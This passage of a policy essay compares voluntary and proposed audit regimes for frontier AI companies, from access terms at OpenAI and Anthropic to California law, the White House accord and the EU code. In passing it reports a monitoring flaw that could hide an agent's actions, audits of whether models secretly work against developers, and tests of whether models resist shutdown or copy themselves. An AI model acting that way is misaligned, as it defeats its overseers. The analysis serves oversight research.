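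METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment removes only part of the incentive to be lenient, because an unpaid assessor can still fear losing access, much as an accountant fears losing a client's fees.

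### Assessors inside the companies

That same summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

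In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's, and not to control what the assessors wrote. But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

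The terms Anthropic announced with METR on October 15 are fairly generous, but other assessors get less favorable ones. The company has three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16:

- Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.
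- METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run.
- Transluce will judge the quality of some of OpenAI's own safety tests. It has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. This is closer to consulting than to an audit, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

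The table compares the Hugging Face investigation with the most extensive arrangement at each company. The Apollo column draws partly on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the attack | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use, but not the models' architecture | Selected models, some unreleased, and versions saved during training |
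| Documents | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Internal systems, except customer data and legally privileged material | Relevant code, data and training results. OpenAI can hold items back for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Staff | Nine researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | People OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others |
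| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None, under METR's usual policy | OpenAI has Apollo under contract |
| Who approves the assessors | OpenAI invited the team | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI, which can approve individual members of many of its assessors' teams |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the scope and terms | Only narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
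| Publication | Yes, after redaction | Yes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports. Anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Under the rule about staff, if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps mistaken gossip out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI early notice of an awkward finding.

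### Reasons for the limits, and objections

The companies mainly fear leaks. Anthropic says some information would help malicious users, and that details of training and computing power are trade secrets. It keeps the architecture of its models from METR because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details after an internal review if an assessment needs them. METR's team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with the company.

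Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects that inspectors are allowed into nuclear plants and aircraft factories, whose owners also have secrets. She is right that companies with secrets can still be inspected. But an NRC inspector is a government employee who never works for a rival power company, while METR has worked with at least four competing developers. The comparison is therefore a better argument for using public inspectors than for giving private ones access to everything.

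OpenAI also argues that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, and expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, similarly describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to give useful results. Leaving that choice to the developer makes sense for ordinary product testing, where the company wants to find the faults, but in an audit it lets the company being audited decide how closely anyone looks.

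Critics complain most about access to people. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before taking the conversation further. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but the employees most worth hearing from may not want their managers to know they have made contact. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI gives its assessors very different amounts of time and access, which will make their findings hard to compare.

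The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the audit. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), transcripts, monitoring tools and staff. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

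This makes it hard to say who is right about the access. Still, one of the claims Apollo has to assess is that models have not worked against OpenAI during internal use, and training records can't settle that. Nightingale expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. When an accountant reports this, investors panic and the company's directors have to act, but nothing forces OpenAI to act if Apollo does the same.

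It would help if assessors logged every request they make and the company's answer. They could then publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them without revealing secrets, so readers would not have to guess at these from an argument on social media.

### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, after the promise of employee-like access and before the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

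Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although the job was to talk to METR. Balesni recalled asking colleagues that week why outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access when OpenAI's chief executive had already publicly promised access.

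Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. The effect on the remaining staff matters more for future audits. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had put together the data, and might not otherwise have learned what was missing. The three say they fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged open disagreement on safety. Boeing's authorised representatives had similar worries about reporting pressure, and Congress responded by giving them a legal right to talk directly to the FAA. Apollo's approved contacts at OpenAI, by contrast, depend on the company's permission.

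### A few dozen people

METR and Apollo are far smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, which each employ thousands of people. In January 2026, METR had at most 50 staff and Apollo at most 20. If neither has grown much since, six people is at least 12% of METR's staff and 30% of Apollo's. Neither could do the same at every frontier developer.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared its new assessors to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. Six people who have to read an entire company's internal documents will spend most of their time keeping up. Krell's firm might gain from more auditing,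 but his point about the number of assessors is hard to dispute. More assessors would help only if the company also gave them more access.

The gap in money is even larger. One of METR's biggest grants, in 2024, was about $17 million. In six days, the Hugging Face team used free access to OpenAI's models worth more than 2% of that amount, so METR could not often afford such an investigation without the auditee's help. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, nearly 300 times METR's grant. Goodfire turned it down, which counts in favour of its independence. But when an auditee might buy its assessor, a harsh report puts at risk a sale worth more than any accountant's annual fee.

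Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and Anthropic says its assessors may not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. These rules are sensible for individuals, but the organisations they work for still rely on AI companies for models, computing power and the invitation to evaluate them.

### What a few voluntary audits can show

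The flaws these assessors found are good evidence regardless of who set the terms of the audits. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, and the pilot at OpenAI had a similar result. The companies had not found these problems themselves, although they had good reason to look for them. Voluntary audits can therefore make AI companies safer even if no outsider learns the details.

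An audit that finds nothing is much harder to learn from. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that one of a company's ten training runs has taught a model to deceive its developers. An assessor is allowed to examine only one run, picked at random, and would notice the problem half the time if it was there. The chance of catching a real problem is 5%, so after a clean report the reader should still put the risk at about 19%. If the company chose the run, the report could be even weaker evidence.

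The companies also can't be ranked on these results. They volunteered, they agreed to different terms, and a company that lets assessors see more will probably have more problems on record. METR's pilot with four developers came closest to a fair comparison, because one organisation assessed all of them over the same month. No second team has yet repeated one of these assessments from the same evidence, so nobody knows how much the findings depend on who did the assessment.

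Outside audits are easier to track in frontier AI than in New York hiring. The students who searched 391 employers' websites could not tell which employers should have had an audit. There are so few frontier developers that anyone can list them and ask each one which outsiders it has given access.

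## Laws and proposals for AI auditing and the older regimes they copy

METR and Apollo are working inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. No American law required the companies to let them in. In September 2026 California passed the first state laws on who may audit AI, and by November its governor wanted to make outside checks of frontier developers compulsory. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six large companies, and the EU has a code of practice.

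These schemes differ in whether the audit is compulsory, who chooses and pays the auditor, who writes the standard, who checks the auditor, and what happens after a bad result. Older industries have tried most of the options.

### Licensed verifiers that nobody has to hire

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on September 9. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law a "voluntary flexible framework".

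Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an auditor applies to California's Government Operations Agency with its proposed tests and methods and evidence of its expertise. The agency must consider the auditor's staff, conflicts of interest and independence. It also needs a procedure for suspending or removing an approved auditor for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The company being assessed can pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

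This is close to how OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has recognised product-testing laboratories since 1988. But OSHA requires a recognised laboratory's approval for some workplace equipment, which creates demand for the laboratories' services, whereas SB 813 creates no such demand. The laboratories also test against published standards, while an IVO largely uses its own methods.

The rule on payment is less useful than it looks. Arthur Andersen's audit fee didn't depend on giving Enron a clean opinion, but Andersen knew that it could lose the client if it gave a harsh one. SB 813 lets the company choose its IVO and doesn't limit how long it can keep the same one.

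An earlier draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Manufacturers also sat on the committee that wrote the American boiler code, though engineers understood boilers much better than anyone yet understands AI. Unless the agency settles on a common standard, two IVOs could judge the same model differently and both keep their designation.

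### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep their clients' records. Legislators replaced its contents with a plan for private bodies to certify AI. They later weakened the protection a certificate would give a developer in court, for example if a worker sued after being injured by an AI system running warehouse machinery.

| Version of SB 813 | How certification or an audit would affect the case |
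|---|---|
| Early draft | The developer would have a defence to liability if the system was certified at the time |
| Later draft | The court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the worker showed otherwise |
| Enacted law | The fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of the enacted wording is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could also help the worker, because the report would be strong evidence of carelessness if the auditor had warned about the machinery and the developer did nothing. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has a reason not to commission an audit, and SB 813 does not require one.

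Dropping the full defence was still the right decision. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been valuable even if it was inaccurate, much as AAA ratings were valuable to banks that needed them to satisfy regulators.

### Compulsory registration without inspections

From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow several independence rules:

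- They may not audit a company if they have a financial or other relationship with it that would probably impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count.
- They may not audit controls or systems that they designed or ran.
- They may not assign someone who held an important job in the area under audit at the same company during the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

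The ban on auditing one's own work would have applied to Andersen, which audited Enron's accounts and also did much of its internal auditing. The rule on auditors taking jobs at the company they audit is weaker than in an earlier draft, which would have made them wait 12 months. They can now start negotiating as soon as the audit ends. This could matter a lot because the field has a few hundred specialists, and developers would like to hire many of them.

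Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. If OpenAI refused to show an auditor key training records, for example, the auditor would have to mention it in the report. But the report goes to the company, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

California's AB 1405 most resembles the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that made audit firms register with the PCAOB. The PCAOB also inspects the firms, whereas California's agency investigates after somebody complains. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software and received two complaints in two years. Outsiders will rarely see a Californian audit report, so the people most likely to complain are the auditor's own employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance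 to fix the problem.

Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplication, but similar professional standards did not prevent the audit failures at Enron.

The definition of a covered audit leaves another gap because it includes only audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer follows its framework probably counts. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may not count, so some of the most important evaluators might never have to register for their main work.

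### The plan to make verification compulsory

On September 18, nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and to open the registry by December 1, 2027, 13 months before AB 1405's. The order doesn't change the date when registration becomes compulsory. Newsom also used it to ask for expert advice on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside developers' offices.

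The state released the resulting recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent checks during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

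The closest precedent is the EU's system for medical devices, in which private notified bodies check products against legal requirements. The Californian plan would improve on it in two ways. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the developer would have to prove that it complied, and a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did. The state might also assign auditors to companies.

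CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that experts want California to *consider* assigning auditors to AI companies instead of letting the companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them. METR doesn't normally take payment from developers, which suggests that removing the fee doesn't remove the pressure. Assignment would help more, and it was part of the reforms that got pollution auditors in Gujarat to report honestly. But Congress also asked the SEC to study assignment for credit ratings after the 2008 crisis, and no such system was adopted.

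The recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. This looks like a mistake, because it taxes thorough audits more than quick ones. With a 20% surcharge, a company that chose a $1 million audit over a $400,000 one would pay $120,000 more in tax. A flat levy on developers could raise the same money without discouraging better audits.

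The plan would let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. The order would apply immediately, and the company could challenge it in court afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The NRC has a comparable power over nuclear reactors. It hesitated to use that power at Davis-Besse, and officials would probably find it even harder to switch off a model that millions of people use at work. IVOs would also test each company's shutdown procedure, including whether a model could resist it or copy itself elsewhere.

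None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on shutdown powers and incident reporting. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's progress on independent evaluation. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, warns that a law passed next year would normally take effect only in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or pass it in a special session and wait about three months. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the law in court, arguing that it violates free speech or due process, or that it regulates beyond California's borders.

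### The dispute over competing verifiers

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues that with licensed verifiers, the state can decide what is safe enough while private specialists update the tests as the technology changes, without waiting for new regulations. AI safety groups mostly supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

Scholl replies that companies will choose whichever verifier is quickest and cheapest. This objection is strong under SB 813 as enacted, because the public half of Fathom's bargain is largely missing: the state hasn't set a standard of its own. IVOs must report each year on their methods and funding but not their findings, so the state can't easily spot one that approves everybody. A company could buy a few weeks of tests or a six-month investigation, and either might be "relevant" in court. A judge could give the better audit more weight, but many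 companies will never face a lawsuit in which the difference matters.

Scholl's objection is much weaker against the November plan, at least if the state assigns the auditors. Companies couldn't pick a lenient auditor, and regulators would see the unredacted findings of every audit. The plan would then look less like the regulatory market that Gillian Hadfield proposed with Jack Clark, in which companies choose their regulator. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the plan.

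The claim about speed is also doubtful. When the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, much of the delay occurred because too few private certifiers, called notified bodies, had qualified. California will have the same problem if every large developer needs continuous checks from the few organisations that can currently do them. But a state agency would also have to recruit from this small group, so delay isn't a good reason to prefer public inspectors.

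### The White House accord

On September 29, six companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a non-binding accord with the White House on controlling their AI systems. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced deadlines, which Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes. By the end of December, each company is to hire an external auditor, and the companies are to publish a timetable for technical controls that stop models from getting into other computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

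The companies will therefore have auditors a month before they have the standards to audit against. Hiring early could be useful if the auditors help spot gaps in the standards. But auditors who help design the controls will later be checking their own work, which AB 1405 forbids.

The accord's structure comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report under Sarbanes-Oxley can go to prison, but the accord has no penalties. In that respect it is closer to American auditing before 1933, when companies hired auditors voluntarily and could decide how much the auditors examined.

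ITPro reports that OpenAI says its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord. Each of the four is examining a particular model, training run or set of tests. Together they could learn a lot, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether OpenAI's controls work as a whole.

Federal law doesn't require any of this. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, hasn't become law. Wiblin thinks Congress doesn't yet have the votes to override a presidential veto of rules like California's, but also doubts that it will preempt the state's rules with weaker ones.

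### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, that describes one way to comply, or show by other means that they meet the requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

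A company that signs the safety part agrees to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its models, in addition to its own tests. The company chooses and pays these evaluators, and no public body has to accredit them. The company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

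The second exception is understandable, since the EU can't require companies to hire evaluators when none are available. But a company could also fail to find evaluators because it offered them too little time, money or access. The exception will be easy to abuse unless officials ask who turned the work down and why.

This part of the code resembles the EU's rules for ordinary products such as kettles, which let manufacturers vouch for their own goods, but it is backed by stronger public powers afterwards. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue (or €15 million, if that is more), and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A bad report from an outside evaluator doesn't automatically trigger any of these measures, but it could give the Commission a reason to use them.

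### A PCAOB or an FAA for AI

California's current laws have no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a body that would also fund evaluators. It objects that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. This is slightly exaggerated, since Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but otherwise fair. The PCAOB has never dealt with this problem, because companies still choose and pay the auditors it supervises. A clearinghouse that paid evaluators would be closer to the central fund in Gujarat.

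An overseer would have an easier job in frontier AI than in accountancy because it would have fewer audits to check. If six developers each had two major audits a year, it could re-examine all 12 instead of a sample. But the recent cuts at the PCAOB show how easily a government can weaken such a body, so a new overseer would need funding that is hard for either the industry or a single unfriendly administration to cut.

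In 2024 Anthropic said it wasn't obvious what kind of testing the law should require, and that the way to learn was to try some. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that the risks had arrived and that the United States should regulate AI the way the FAA regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

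Anthropic's accompanying proposal, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, would give evaluators each developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would then state in a published review whether they disagreed with the developer. METR already reviews Anthropic's reports in much this way, so the requirement would burden Anthropic less than competitors with no such arrangement, though it could still be a good idea.

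The comparison with the FAA is a bit misleading. The FAA relies mostly on manufacturers' own employees to check aircraft, while Amodei wants independent testers backed by a state that can keep a product off the market. That is how the EU regulates medical devices. The FAA also usually takes at least five years to certify a new airliner, while AI companies often release several models a year. An AI regulator would have to decide within weeks, or do most of its work before a model was finished.

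Reversing an AI release is also harder than grounding an aircraft, as the FAA can do, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule about releases doesn't cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The Californian plan covers such models better because its checks would begin during training.

### The designs side by side

The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act and treats the November recommendations as a proposal.

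| | Compulsory? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who writes the standard? | Who checks the auditor? | What follows a bad result? | Closest older regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | No | The company | Largely the IVO, from existing standards | State agency, which can remove it | Nothing automatic; the audit may matter in court | OSHA's recognised laboratories, without the duty to use them |
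| AB 1405 | Registration is, the audit isn't | The company | Existing industry standards | State agency, after complaints; accountancy board for accountants | The company gets a list of faults | PCAOB registration, without inspections |
| California's November plan | Yes, for large developers | The company would pay; the state might choose | The state; IVOs would write the tests | The state, through licences | Court orders; shutdown in an emergency | Notified bodies, plus the NRC's power to shut reactors |
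| White House accord | No | The company | The companies | Nobody | No penalty | American auditing before 1933 |
| EU code | For signatories, with exceptions | The company | The code, with much left to the company | No accreditation | The Commission can fine the company or restrict the model | EU rules for ordinary products |
| PCAOB-style overseer | Depends on the proposal | Undecided; a clearinghouse would fund evaluators | The overseer | The overseer, by inspection | Mostly affects the auditor | The PCAOB |
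| Amodei's proposal | Yes, above a size limit | Mostly the company | The government | Undecided | The government could block or reverse a release | Notified bodies, more than the FAA |

New York City's hiring law would look fairly strong in such a table, yet very few employers seem to have published an audit. Nobody could have predicted this from the law's wording, because publication depended on how employers interpreted the law's scope and how hard the city looked for violations.

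Similar details will matter in California. AB 1405 creates a fund for the registry, but the agency can spend the money only with the legislature's approval. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that the state's management of AI risks will be shaped for years by early decisions, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in safety frameworks, and which incident reports to deal with first. Officials can make these decisions well or badly under the same law. The first real evidence on SB 813 will come after May 2027, when it becomes clear who applies to be an IVO and whether the agency turns anyone down.
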